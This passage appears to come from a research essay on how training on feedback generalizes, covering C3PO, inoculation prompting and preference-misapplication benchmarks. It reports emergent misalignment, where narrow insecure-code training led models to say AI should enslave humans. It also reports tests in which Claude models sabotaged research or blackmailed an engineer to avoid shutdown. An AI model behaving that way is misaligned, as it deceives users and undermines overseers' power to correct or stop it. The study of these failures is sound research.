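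The amplification may also explain why preference training alone did so badly in scope, with an S_in of 0.326, when a method without restraints would be expected to follow the remark too much. If its answers degenerated, as with the 23 questions about the chatbot, GPT-4 may no longer have rated them as following the remark well. Adding the two restraining terms raised S_in to 0.563 and cut S_out from 0.517 to 0.150, so the examples of what not to change seem to have stabilized the training in general.

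The two versions of context distillation help show what each part of C3PO does. Distillation with negative examples spread the correction slightly less than C3PO, with an S_out of 0.133, but the model followed the feedback much less. The negative examples therefore limit the spread, and the preference pairs mainly help the model follow the feedback.

### By 30% or to 30%?

According to the published abstract, C3PO follows feedback about as well as prompting does and reduces overgeneralization by 30%. In the table, however, S_out fell from 0.503 with prompting to 0.150 with C3PO, a drop of 0.353, or 70%.

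C3PO reduced overgeneralization from 0.503 to 0.150, which is 29.8% of its former level. The simplest explanation for the abstract's figure is that it should say "to 30%" instead of "by 30%". The 30% might also be a cautious rounding of the 35-point drop. The paper never derives the number, so the table is the better guide, and it shows a larger reduction than the abstract does.

"Comparably" errs in the other direction by understating the loss of adherence, which the project's web page also describes as minor. The adherence score S_in fell by a sixth, from 0.677 to 0.563, and the stated uncertainty on each figure is only about 0.03. A user would probably notice a drop of that size.

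### Two remarks at once, and a stricter restraint

To handle more than one piece of feedback, Stephan and colleagues trained a separate low-rank adapter on each piece, then added the adapters together for ten pairs. The merged models followed both pieces of feedback about as well as the separate models followed one, and their behavior changed no more on prompts where the feedback didn't apply.

That is encouraging, but it involves only two adapters. Each adapter causes some unwanted change, and these changes might add up for a user with fifty remarks. We also can't learn much from a random pair about remarks that overlap, such as a request for shorter emails to the boss and a request for more detail in anything about the budget.

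A second experiment replaced the restraining terms with a stricter one. The original terms ask only that the model keep giving a high probability to one particular answer. The stricter version compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next word, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(w) · log(π₀(w)/π(w)),

which is zero only if the two agree on every word w. The researchers expected this fuller comparison to help, but it substantially reduced adherence in scope. They suggest that the model may need freedom to make small changes elsewhere in order to learn the remark.

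This result is a little surprising because, averaged over many answers sampled from the original model, the looser term equals the KL divergence plus a constant, so the two should push the weights in nearly the same direction. The difference must come from something more practical, such as how loosely a single sampled answer constrains the model or how heavily the stricter term counted in the total.

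Later work on emergent misalignment has had better results with a KL penalty. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways of preventing unwanted spread when only a little data on the desired behaviour is available. Mixing that data into training was not enough. A simple KL penalty on the data beat more sophisticated methods, but every method lost some of the new skill in exchange for good behaviour elsewhere. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* reports that a KL penalty on other subjects produced models that gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. Those projects restrained harmful behaviour that spreads very widely, while C3PO had to distinguish an email to Jared from an email to someone else. A KL penalty may suit the first task better, but its weight matters in both, and the failure in 2024 doesn't rule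 it out for verbal feedback.

### What GPT-4 decided

The design's weakest point is its reliance on GPT-4, which wrote half of the remarks, wrote the prompts that determined what was in scope, and graded the answers for all but 14 remarks. If GPT-4 got a remark's scope wrong, the training data and the test would both contain the error, and C3PO would score well for learning it.

This is a real worry for some of the remarks, because their literal scope is narrower than the one the user probably has in mind. In one, the user tells the model to assume that she has a Golden Retriever when she asks for advice on her pet's health. She would presumably also want the model to remember the breed when she asks which brush to buy. But a question about brushes is a natural near-scope prompt, since it concerns pets but not their health. If it were used as one, C3PO would train the model to answer as if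 it didn't know about the dog, and S_out would count any mention of the breed as an error. In another remark, the user says that she lives in Alaska but limits this to questions about the weather.

The prompts were also easier than real ones. GPT-4 was instructed to write in-scope prompts that clearly fell within the topic, and near-scope prompts so clearly outside it that a person would never need to edit the answer. This deliberately excluded borderline cases, where users and models are most likely to disagree. The sample prompts also name the recipient, as in a request to text Jared about a fundraising deck, while a real user might type "tell him I'll be late" and leave the model to work out who "him" is.

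The test prompts came from the same 32 categories per remark as the training prompts, with about a fifth of each category held back. The scores therefore show that the model learned GPT-4's boundary within those categories, but not how it handles kinds of near-scope prompts that GPT-4 didn't generate.

S_out has two further weaknesses. It ignores the direction of a change, so chance differences between two answers to the same prompt count as change, and an untrained model compared with itself would score above zero. Without that score as a baseline, it is hard to say how much of C3PO's 0.150 is real spread. S_out also measures change only in the quality that the remark concerns. In the clinic example, C3PO's in-scope brochure had the right format, but its first answer broke off after "These programs include:". A similar fault in an unrelated answer might not affect S_out.

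Finally, Mistral-7B was small even for 2024. It had to judge whether a remark was relevant and revise its own answers, and current models do both far better. The 0.503 score for prompting is best read as a result for that model. The argument about training data depends less on model size, since a larger model trained only on in-scope examples also has no examples of where the correction shouldn't apply.

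### Later tests of the idea

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for near-scope examples, though it didn't set out to test C3PO. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues trained four small open models on answers that were right in their own setting, then asked similar questions in a setting where the same answer would be wrong. In one case, the models learned to recommend keeping and sharing research data, and were then asked about app users' personal data. In another, they learned to select animals for breeding by sex, and were then asked about fairness between men and women.

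Each training set had 1,000 examples. The share of privacy questions that the models answered badly rose from between 0.2% and 2.4% before training to between 11.9% and 31.2% afterwards. On gender equality, it rose from at most 3.4% to between 29.2% and 51.1%. The models' scores on broad safety tests barely changed, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

Bakman and colleagues then tried to prevent the spread in the privacy case. Adding general safety examples to the training data, even 4,000 of them, did not reliably help, but adding just 50 good answers about users' privacy brought the rate of bad answers back to its original level. In C3PO's terms, the general safety examples are like unrelated prompts, and the 50 privacy examples are near-scope. Bakman and colleagues suggest that the spread happens because the models represent the two kinds of question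 very similarly, so a change to the weights that affects one also affects the other unless an example prevents it.

If the same holds for verbal feedback, C3PO may need far fewer than its 960 near-scope prompts, provided that they cover the right cases. Finding those cases is the hard part. Bakman and colleagues knew which questions would go wrong because they had designed them, and they call preventing errors without that knowledge an open problem. C3PO uses a strong model to guess which cases to cover.

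The study also tested two prompt-based fixes for the trained models. An instruction to distinguish carefully between contexts reduced bad answers about privacy by up to 6 percentage points but sometimes increased them on the other subjects. Adding a few good answers from the affected domain to the prompt almost eliminated the problem in nearly every case. Similarly, in the 2024 results, telling Mistral-7B to be selective did little, but training it on examples did a lot.

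The spread also happens with ordinary training data. Bakman and colleagues found 391 harmless questions in Dolly, a popular public training set, that ask the model to choose between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Models trained on these questions became more willing to say which group of job applicants an employer should avoid, and the effect was larger than with 391 random Dolly examples. The study didn't involve verbal feedback, and the errors were moral rather than stylistic, but the cause looks much the same.

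C3PO's preference pairs compare an answer with a complete rewrite, so training can amplify many accidental differences between the two. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had people mark the passages they liked and disliked and say why. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each step became a preference pair. Training on these small edits worked better than training on full rewrites or on ordinary votes between two answers. For the Python remark, such a pair might differ only in whether a paragraph of explanation follows the code. The evaluation measured answer quality, so whether smaller edits also spread less is still a guess.

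Context distillation has improved too. The version in the 2024 comparison trained the model on answers that had already been revised. In a newer version from Ye and colleagues, the model learns from answers it writes during training. When they distilled long instructions, including one for medical questions, the newer version did better than the older kind on the task itself. It also did better on a separate test of following instructions, which means the model lost less of its general ability. That test didn't measure whether the medical instructions also affected answers to near-scope questions, such as ones about veterinary care.

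C3PO is also slow, since every remark needs its own dataset and training run. *vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network. It turns written feedback into a low-rank adapter immediately, with no further training. After an agent fails at a task, another model explains what went wrong, the hypernetwork turns the explanation into a new adapter, and the agent tries again. With a model of 4 billion weights, the success rate was 13.9% higher in a simulated household and 18.2% higher in a simulated shop than with an earlier method that keeps such feedback in the prompt.

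Spreading matters little in that set-up, because each new adapter replaces the last one and serves a single task. It would matter if the adapters became permanent, and Wen and colleagues do merge some of them into a lasting change that carries over to new tasks. Spreading is useful there, since a lesson about searching one kitchen should help in the next. But the hypernetwork learns only from successful attempts in which the feedback was relevant, and its loss has no equivalent of C3PO's two restraining terms. Nothing in this training specifically teaches it to turn "no emojis in emails to my boss" into an adapter that leaves other emails alone. Adding near-scope examples would be an obvious next experiment.

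By late 2026, newer research treated C3PO's approach as background. *More Than a Score* (2026), which uses written feedback to train recommendation systems, spends half a sentence on building synthetic preference data while limiting changes in unrelated contexts, before discussing newer methods that combine critiques with scalar rewards during training. Most of this newer work tests whether feedback makes a model better at its task, and less of it examines what else changed. No published study appears to have rerun C3PO on a current model, with people deciding the scope, or with remarks like "too long" that don't state a scope.

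## Why does training carry some lessons too far and others not far enough?

C3PO keeps a lesson narrow by training on prompts where the lesson doesn't apply. Most training on feedback includes no such prompts. Without them, how far a lesson spreads seems to depend on what the training examples have in common and which other prompts the model already represents similarly to those examples.

### Learning from the user's next message

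The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues use to learn from users' replies shows which words of an answer a reply counts against. It works token by token, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, it compares the probability that the model originally gave that token with the probability it gives the same token when the prompt also includes the user's next message. The training signal is the log of the ratio:

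A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ],

where x is the conversation so far, o is the user's next message, y_i is the token and y_<i is the part of the answer before it. Training makes tokens with a positive A_i more likely and tokens with a negative A_i less likely.

In the paper's example, a user writes, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model answers, "YES, water is wet," and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are illustrative.

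| Token | Without the complaint | With the complaint | A_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.10 |
| , (comma) | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.34 |

The answer should have stopped after "YES", so most of the penalty falls on the comma that follows, and "YES" itself becomes slightly more likely. A thumbs-down would have penalized both equally, because standard methods for learning from scores give every token in an answer the same credit or blame.

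How precisely training penalizes errors depends on the form of the feedback. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a small model on hard mathematics problems with a similar method. When a critic model repeated the correct steps and rewrote only the faulty ones, the penalties clustered around the errors. When the prompt instead included a complete reference solution, nearly every token was penalized, even in a fully correct answer, because the reference solution used different wording. The model also answered more problems correctly after training with the targeted critiques (35.8%) than with the reference solutions (30.6%), though with only 30 test problems the gap is uncertain.

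Even approval tended to make a correct step less likely if the critic wrote only "This step is correct" without repeating the step. For the same reason, a user who pastes in her own rewrite of an email may teach the model more than she intended, since her version will differ from the draft in many ways she doesn't care about.

### Gains from 14,000 conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on about 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected for signs of feedback. They also tried the same number of conversations picked at random. Each set supplied about 50,000 replies.

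| Benchmark | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard (mathematics and code) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest but consistent for the selected conversations. A model half the size gained more on AlpacaEval (8.2 points) but lost 1.2 points on mathematics and code. Copying the old answers can't explain the gains, because the smaller model's AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 when the researchers trained it only to imitate those answers.

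Training on random conversations didn't ruin the model, probably in part because the model learns almost nothing from unrelated replies. If a user asks for an email and then types "What is 27*4?", the new message barely changes the probabilities of the words in the email.

These benchmarks measure general quality, though, and they wouldn't reveal whether one person's wish had leaked into another person's emails.

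### A new request that counts against the old answer

The harder case is a reply that concerns the answer without criticizing it, such as "Now make it formal." In a very similar example from the paper, the user asks for a formal, professional rewrite of an email, and words in the draft such as "Quick", "Hey" and "Just" get large penalties. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, the model will therefore write more formally when the user later needs help with work emails.

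This user may want that, or she may only have been moving on to a next step, and the formula doesn't distinguish the two cases. The prompt that includes her message describes it as a future user message and instructs the model to use it to guide the answer. It therefore presents every message as guidance for the previous answer, even one that only asks for something else.

The paper doesn't measure whether such a lesson affects later work emails, or whether it also affects a birthday message. Its personalization experiments come closest. In one, a simulated user who always preferred concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing replied to a model's summaries. A judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 replies, and more than 95% after 200.

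In all of these experiments, the user's preference applied to every prompt, and nobody made a one-off request. One simulated user disliked emojis in the assistant's responses, which is like the earlier emoji remark but not limited to the boss. The simulated users commented only on how well an answer fitted their profile, and the judge used the same profile. A model that applied the lesson everywhere would therefore get full marks.

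The researchers also reversed a user's preference after 250 replies, and the model soon followed the new preference. So a lesson carried too far needn't be permanent, as long as the user notices it and keeps objecting.

### Keeping the remark as a condition

Luo and colleagues avoid turning the remark into a standing habit. Their feedback-conditional policy is a model trained on prompts, answers and the feedback that each answer received, with the feedback placed in front of the prompt. The model learns which answers tend to draw which remarks:

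π(y | x, c) ∝ π₀(y | x) · p(c | x, y),

where π₀ is the original model and p(c | x, y) is the chance that answer y to prompt x draws the remark c.

Suppose the original model writes short and long answers equally often, and users say "Too long" after 2% of the short ones and 30% of the long ones. An answer that received this remark was long with probability 0.30/(0.30 + 0.02), or about 94%. So a model trained to produce answers given the feedback they received will usually write a *long* answer if someone puts "Too long" in front of the prompt. To get a short one, the user puts in the praise she hopes to give the answer, such as "clear and concise".

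The same complaint would have the opposite effect in Kleine Buening and colleagues' method. Their idealized argument for the method uses essentially the same formula, which, taken literally, would make a complaint count in favour of the answer that provoked it. The instruction to treat the message as guidance makes the complaint count against the answer instead.

Luo and colleagues' model learned to respond to the feedback it was conditioned on. It got 68.5% of a set of mathematics problems right when conditioned on wholly positive feedback and 17.1% when conditioned on feedback that the answer was incoherent and incomplete, compared with 63.8% for the original model. When the feedback mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of its answers contained code, compared with 22.7% when the feedback was positive.

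This makes it safer to train on a remark like "Too long", because the model doesn't learn from the remark alone to write less everywhere. But someone has to choose the right condition for each new request. A user who puts "clear and concise" in front of every request will get concise reports too.

Length also caused problems in a later stage of training, in which the model wrote answers to fit positive feedback, received new feedback from GPT-5-nano, and trained on the results. When the positive feedback praised concision, the answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable. Luo and colleagues suspect a loop in which short answers earned approval that made the next ones shorter still, and leaving out conditions about length stopped it. They used reasoning problems and simulated feedback, so the experiments don't show how well the model limits a condition to the cases a user intended.

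### When narrow examples teach a broad lesson

The clearest evidence that training can carry lessons too far comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. Each request was answered with code that had a security hole, with no explanation. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests.

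The trained model also gave misaligned answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. It did so on 20% of a selected set of questions, for example by declaring that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

In a control experiment especially relevant to feedback, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for code with security holes, for example for teaching. Training on these examples didn't cause similar misbehaviour. Since the answers were the same, they suggest that whether misbehaviour spreads depends on the intent the model infers behind the answers. Unexplained security holes look malicious, and malice can also appear in tasks other than coding.

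Another of their experiments used context distillation, which can also train a remark into a model's weights. They told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers, and it often produced 666 and 911. They then removed the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the sequences. Some of the general misbehaviour reappeared, even though the training data contained only numbers. It was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training data.

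Training examples don't have to be harmful to cause misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to express unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became more likely to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. This is a little worrying for verbal feedback, because many users have unusual tastes and ask for responses that suit them.

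It is less clear why the lesson spreads. We saw evidence with C3PO that a general rule can be easier for a model to learn than a narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by varying the learning schedule on one narrow dataset. They found no strong run that fitted the data equally well and behaved better elsewhere. They could also partly predict which questions would go wrong from the model's internal activations on those questions before the narrow training. This suggests that a lesson spreads between questions that the model already represents as similar, which may not be the ones a user would consider similar.

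The size of the effect is uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still contested and cites work in which the measured rates shifted substantially when a different judge scored the same answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it brittle. At first, a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of that cure depended on a difference in answer length and disappeared once the researchers evened the lengths out.

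All of these studies train models on examples, and none tests a user's remark that is meant to apply in a particular situation. Training on examples generated from such a remark probably creates similar pressures. But thousands of examples that all point the same way have a far stronger effect than one user's correction in a large and varied dataset, and insecure code is stronger evidence of its writer's character than a missing emoji is. The studies make it plausible that training on a remark could change a model's behavior in unexpected situations, but they don't show how often this happens.

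### Naming the trait during training

Tan and colleagues also propose a remedy called inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts telling the model to show the unwanted trait, then removes the instruction when the model is deployed.

Their simplest example uses mathematics questions answered in Spanish, with every answer in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model writes in Spanish and in capitals even on unrelated prompts. If the training prompts include "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to write in capitals but almost always answers in English once the instruction is gone. If the instruction is about capitals instead, the model learns to answer in Spanish but doesn't learn to use capitals.

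Tan and colleagues explain this in terms of surprise. When the prompt asks for Spanish, the model would already predict a Spanish answer, so training on that answer does little to change its general behaviour. The same idea explains why training on insecure code did no wider harm when the user had asked for it.

The instruction has to describe the trait. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced how far the effects of training on insecure code, cheating on tasks and unusual tastes spread, while a prompt that only mentioned writing code didn't. Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that the instructions that best brought out a behaviour before training also tended to contain it best, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. A developer can therefore roughly estimate how well an instruction will work before training on it.

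Inoculation is roughly the reverse of context distillation, because it puts the instruction in the training prompt so that the model won't learn to follow it when the prompt leaves it out.

For the emoji remark, a developer could add "You never use emojis" to the training prompts about emails to the boss, in the hope that the model will apply the general ban only when that sentence is present. The insecure-code result is encouraging because the inoculated model still wrote insecure code without the added prompt and lost mostly the wider misbehaviour. The Spanish result is less encouraging because the habit named in the prompt almost vanished. Leaving emojis out for the boss and leaving them out for everyone are the same habit in different places, so inoculation might remove both, and Tan and colleagues' experiments don't show whether it would.

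Inoculation also hides a trait more than it removes it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a model showed misaligned behaviour on one test at a rate of 0.21 by default and 0.51 when the prompt resembled the training cue. Prompts that *negated* the cue also often brought the behaviour back. By analogy, telling an inoculated assistant that emojis are allowed might make it avoid them.

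*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the similarity between a model's internal representations of a prompt and of the training prompt better predicts whether the prompt brings back a suppressed behaviour than the prompt's wording does. This fits Zhang and colleagues' result, though the evidence is a correlation across only two behaviours.

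One way to teach a model where a lesson applies is to train it on more examples where the lesson doesn't apply. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) pairs examples of good behaviour with neutral prompts, unrelated statements and negated versions of the inoculation prompt. These examples serve a similar purpose to C3PO's near-scope prompts, since they show the model where the inoculation prompt's effect should stop.

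### Lessons that stay too narrow

Undergeneralization is easy to overlook because it doesn't show up in tests made of familiar cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a serious example from Anthropic's training. In tests with fictional scenarios, earlier Claude models sometimes sabotaged research, framed someone for a crime or blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22% of the time across three such tests.

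The team tried to fix this by generating thousands of similar situations and training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't misbehave. This reduced misbehaviour only to 15%, even though every example showed the right choice in a situation much like the test.

The team then used extra instructions when generating answers, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and be open about uncertainty, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant still made the right choice in these answers, but it also tended to discuss its values and why the bad option was wrong. Training on the best set of these answers reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and training on a set nearly three times as large reduced it to about 1%.

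Kutasov and colleagues report that training on cases that resembled the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. A low score on the original test had therefore become misleading, because it suggested a general improvement that hadn't happened.

A very different dataset did better. In it, a *user* facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the assistant answers carefully, in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. With 3 million tokens of these conversations, the model did as well on the original tests as it had with 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and it had the best overall score for misbehaviour on the audit.

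The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it. Without that step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly less than before training, so answers that only sound thoughtful may teach a model very little.

Kutasov and colleagues largely conclude that models generalize a lesson further when trained on reasons than on examples, but the evidence is a little weaker than that. The drop from 15% to 3% is the cleaner comparison because both datasets used the same sort of situation, though it comes from tests that resemble the training data. The audit result compares datasets that differ in how much reasoning they include, but also in who faces the dilemma, what the assistant is doing and how the team wrote the answers.

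Variety also helped without any added reasoning. The model improved faster on the dilemma tests when the team added more varied system prompts and unneeded tool descriptions to ordinary safety training. Training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

The problem persists in newer models. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

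### Why bad code spread and good choices didn't

Training on 6,000 pieces of insecure code changed one model's whole character, while training on 10,000 good decisions barely changed another's behaviour in near-identical situations. The models and tests differ, so any explanation is partly a guess, but much of the gap could come from how far the examples differed from what each model already did. GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before training, so every example pushed it towards a new account of what kind of assistant it was. Claude Sonnet 4 already made the right choice 78% of the time, so it had little to learn from most examples of a right choice.

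A result in Kutasov and colleagues' appendix supports this. They also trained on very well-behaved answers preceded by an instruction to stop at nothing, which made the good behaviour more surprising, and report that this reduced misbehaviour more. Inoculation does the opposite by pairing answers with instructions that match them, which keeps the lesson weak.

How far a lesson spreads probably also depends on which explanations fit the examples. Nothing in the insecure code explains its security holes, and the simplest explanation for them is broad. When a transcript shows the assistant ignoring a chance to blackmail someone, there is a narrow explanation, that the assistant was doing its task.

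### Giving a reason with a correction

If that is right, giving a reason could help with both failures by making clear which explanation the model should use. In Betley and colleagues' control experiment, stating a purpose in the request kept the model from overgeneralizing the lesson. In Kutasov and colleagues' work, including explanations in the answers seems to have helped the model apply the lesson more broadly.

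Suppose the user adds a reason to the emoji remark. She might say that her boss finds emojis unprofessional, or that her boss's email program shows them as empty boxes. The instruction is the same, but the cases around it come out differently:

| Request | Boss finds them unprofessional | Boss's program can't display them |
|---|---|---|
| An email to the boss | No emojis | No emojis |
| A message to the boss in a chat app | No emojis | Emojis are fine |
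| A printed report for the boss | No emojis | Emojis are fine |
| An email to a friend who uses the same program | Emojis are fine | No emojis |

The literal remark doesn't cover three of these requests. Without a reason, a model has to guess about each one, and preference pairs built only from emails to the boss would fit either column. A reason helps in the same way as the descriptions in the mushroom game, where advice about what a colour was worth helped with mushrooms the guide had never seen.

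This remains a hypothesis about feedback. Betley and colleagues changed the user's request, and Kutasov and colleagues changed the assistant's answers. Neither compared a correction such as "no emojis in emails to my boss" with the same correction plus "because she finds them unprofessional". A direct test would be to train on both versions and check prompts like those in the table. The user would decide what the right answers are.

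The reason a user gives for feedback can also lead a model to apply it too broadly. "Emojis look unprofessional" applies to all emojis, so a model that learns it might remove them from the user's cheerful posts about her bakery. "My boss finds them unprofessional" is safer because it names the person whose opinion matters.

Most users won't give a reason for a correction, and a system that turns remarks into training examples could invent one. A wrong guess might do more damage than the bare correction, since the model would learn to leave emojis out of the chat app when the only problem was an old email program. Asking the user, who is the only person in the conversation who knows, would take one line: "Is that her taste, or do they not display properly?"

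## How often do models apply remembered preferences where they do not belong?

A model can also overgeneralize feedback without any training, by applying a stored preference to an answer where it doesn't belong. In one 2026 test, leading models used almost nine in ten of the preferences that suited a task, but also between 41% and 86% of those that didn't.

### Jokes in a loan application

In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep a user's everyday tastes out of formal letters. They made up ten users, each with a memory of about 152 statements. Most are facts that a letter might need, but five are preferences about the writing: the assistant's role (such as a comedian), the format (a school newsletter), the tone (humorous), markers such as emojis, and a nickname.

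Each user needs 39 letters, each with a recipient and a purpose, such as applying to a bank officer for a loan. With ten users and five preferences, that makes 1,950 judgements about whether a preference belongs in a letter. In a letter to a tax agent, for example, bold formatting is suitable but a humorous tone isn't. Three of the researchers labelled the cases independently and kept only those on which all three agreed. On average, 1.7 of the five preferences suit a letter.

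Yoon and colleagues report the share of unsuitable preferences that each model used (the misapplication rate) and the share of suitable preferences that it used (the appropriate application rate). The table shows both rates for six of the ten models.

| Model | Misapplication (lower is better) | Appropriate application (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% | 2.2 |
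| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 87.6% | 26.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 87.9% | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% | 46.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.0% | 68.8% | 10.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.5% | 49.8% | 11.3 |

As with C3PO's two scores, the misapplication rate means little without the rate at which a model applies suitable preferences. Mistral 7B, a small and old model, had the lowest misapplication rate, but it also missed half of the suitable preferences. The difference between the two rates is a better measure of how selective a model is. By that measure, GPT-5.2 was the most selective, and Gemini 3 Pro hardly distinguished between the two kinds of preference.

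At these rates, with 3.3 unsuitable preferences per letter, GPT-5.2 put about 1.4 of them into a typical letter and Gemini 3 Pro put in nearly three. One letter to a tenant-screening company compared the user's rental history to a salad bar at a donut convention. A loan application greeted the bank officer as "Financial Wizard", and a letter to an insurance agent was from "Rambo".

All ten models could list the user's preferences perfectly when asked, so the errors weren't failures of memory. Yoon and colleagues conclude that models treat preferences as rules that hold everywhere, and that models that apply more of the suitable preferences also apply more of the unsuitable ones. The second claim is only partly right, because five of the ten models had almost the same appropriate application rate, between 87% and 89%, while their misapplication rates ranged from 41% to 86%.

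Reasoning before answering didn't help by default. It raised both rates in the two model families that Yoon and colleagues could test with and without it. The reasoning versions were also better at following instructions in general, and one suggested explanation is that they break a prompt into a list of things to do and include each preference as an item. If so, they mistake preferences for instructions as well as misjudging where they apply, because "she prefers a humorous tone" describes the user and doesn't request a joke.

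GPT-5.2 was fairly good at dropping an unsuitable role or format, but every model that the researchers compared by preference type often added unsuitable emojis and nicknames. A model can add these without changing anything else in the letter. Misapplied preferences could still make the letter worse. On a five-point scale for completing the task, Gemini 3 Pro's letters fell from 4.9 to 3.7 when the preferences were in memory, while GPT-5.2's score didn't fall.

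### Strong rhythms at bedtime

Feng and colleagues built a dataset called RPEval to test models on everyday requests, which have looser conventions than formal letters. It contains 8,255 request-preference pairs, including a manually checked test set of 953. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help her sleep.

Each pair has one of three labels. "Ignore" means that the preference should not affect the answer, as with the sleep music. "Support" means that the preference could improve the answer, but the answer should also include general suggestions. "Dominate" means that the answer must follow the preference.

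When the correct label was "ignore", people chose it 86% of the time, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3, 28% for GPT-4.1, 12% for GPT-5 and 6% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The models' prompt included a reminder to consider whether the preference applied. In a harder version with three to eight irrelevant preferences at once, people labelled the whole set correctly 75% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-5.

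Feng and colleagues describe this as inverse scaling, in which more capable models do worse. The three large models fit that pattern, but the smallest model did worst of all, so there is little evidence for the trend.

They explain the failures mainly by attraction: a model tends to reuse words and styles that are already in its context. In their example, a user asks for a gift for a cat, and the memory contains an unrelated preference involving lively reunions. Words such as "reunion" and "lively" become more probable, which pushes the answer towards suggesting a party. The evidence for the underlying effect comes from *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), which found that models give a higher score to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one, although meaning also affects the strength of the effect.

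Attraction could plausibly explain a stray emoji or nickname. It is a less convincing explanation for GPT-5's 12%, because in that test the model only had to pick a label and didn't write an answer where stray words could appear.

### Profiles and guesses

Unneeded personal information can also change what an answer recommends. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave 13 models the same questions with and without information about the user. The information was a profile (age, job, health, mood, preferences and so on), some past conversations, or both. Their test, PRISK, has 3,000 cases and three main scores, all of which run from 0 to 100, with higher being better:

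- Relevance falls when an answer brings in personal details that the question doesn't need.
- Breadth is the share of the options useful to this user that the answer mentions.
- Neutrality falls when an answer bends towards the user's opinions.

The table shows how the scores changed for four of the models when the profile was added to the question.

| Model | Relevance | Breadth | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
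| GPT-5.4-mini | 100 → 97 | 87 → 47 | 100 → 65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 → 86 | 87 → 34 | 76 → 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 → 27 | 86 → 40 | 49 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 → 11 | 71 → 37 | 55 → 1 |

When the models had both the profile and past conversations, the average scores across all 13 fell by 45.9, 41.7 and 61.7 points. These scores need to be considered separately. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, almost never mentioned the profile unnecessarily, yet it left out about half of the options that would have been useful to the user, who would see nothing odd in the answer.

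Past conversations alone lowered relevance much less, with scores between 85 and 100. But a separate step first decided whether to fetch any conversations, so some questions may have come without them, whereas the profile was always included. Wang and colleagues also attached the profile to the user's question. By Grice's reasoning, a listener should assume that whatever comes with a question is relevant to it, so the models' misuse of the profile is partly excusable.

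Models also guess at things users never told them. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) gave 12 models three facts about a made-up user and set six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's home. In the paper's illustrative example, a user mentions being a software engineer, going rock climbing and having a cat that knocked over the coffee, and the model assumes the user has a minimalist apartment and likes indie rock.

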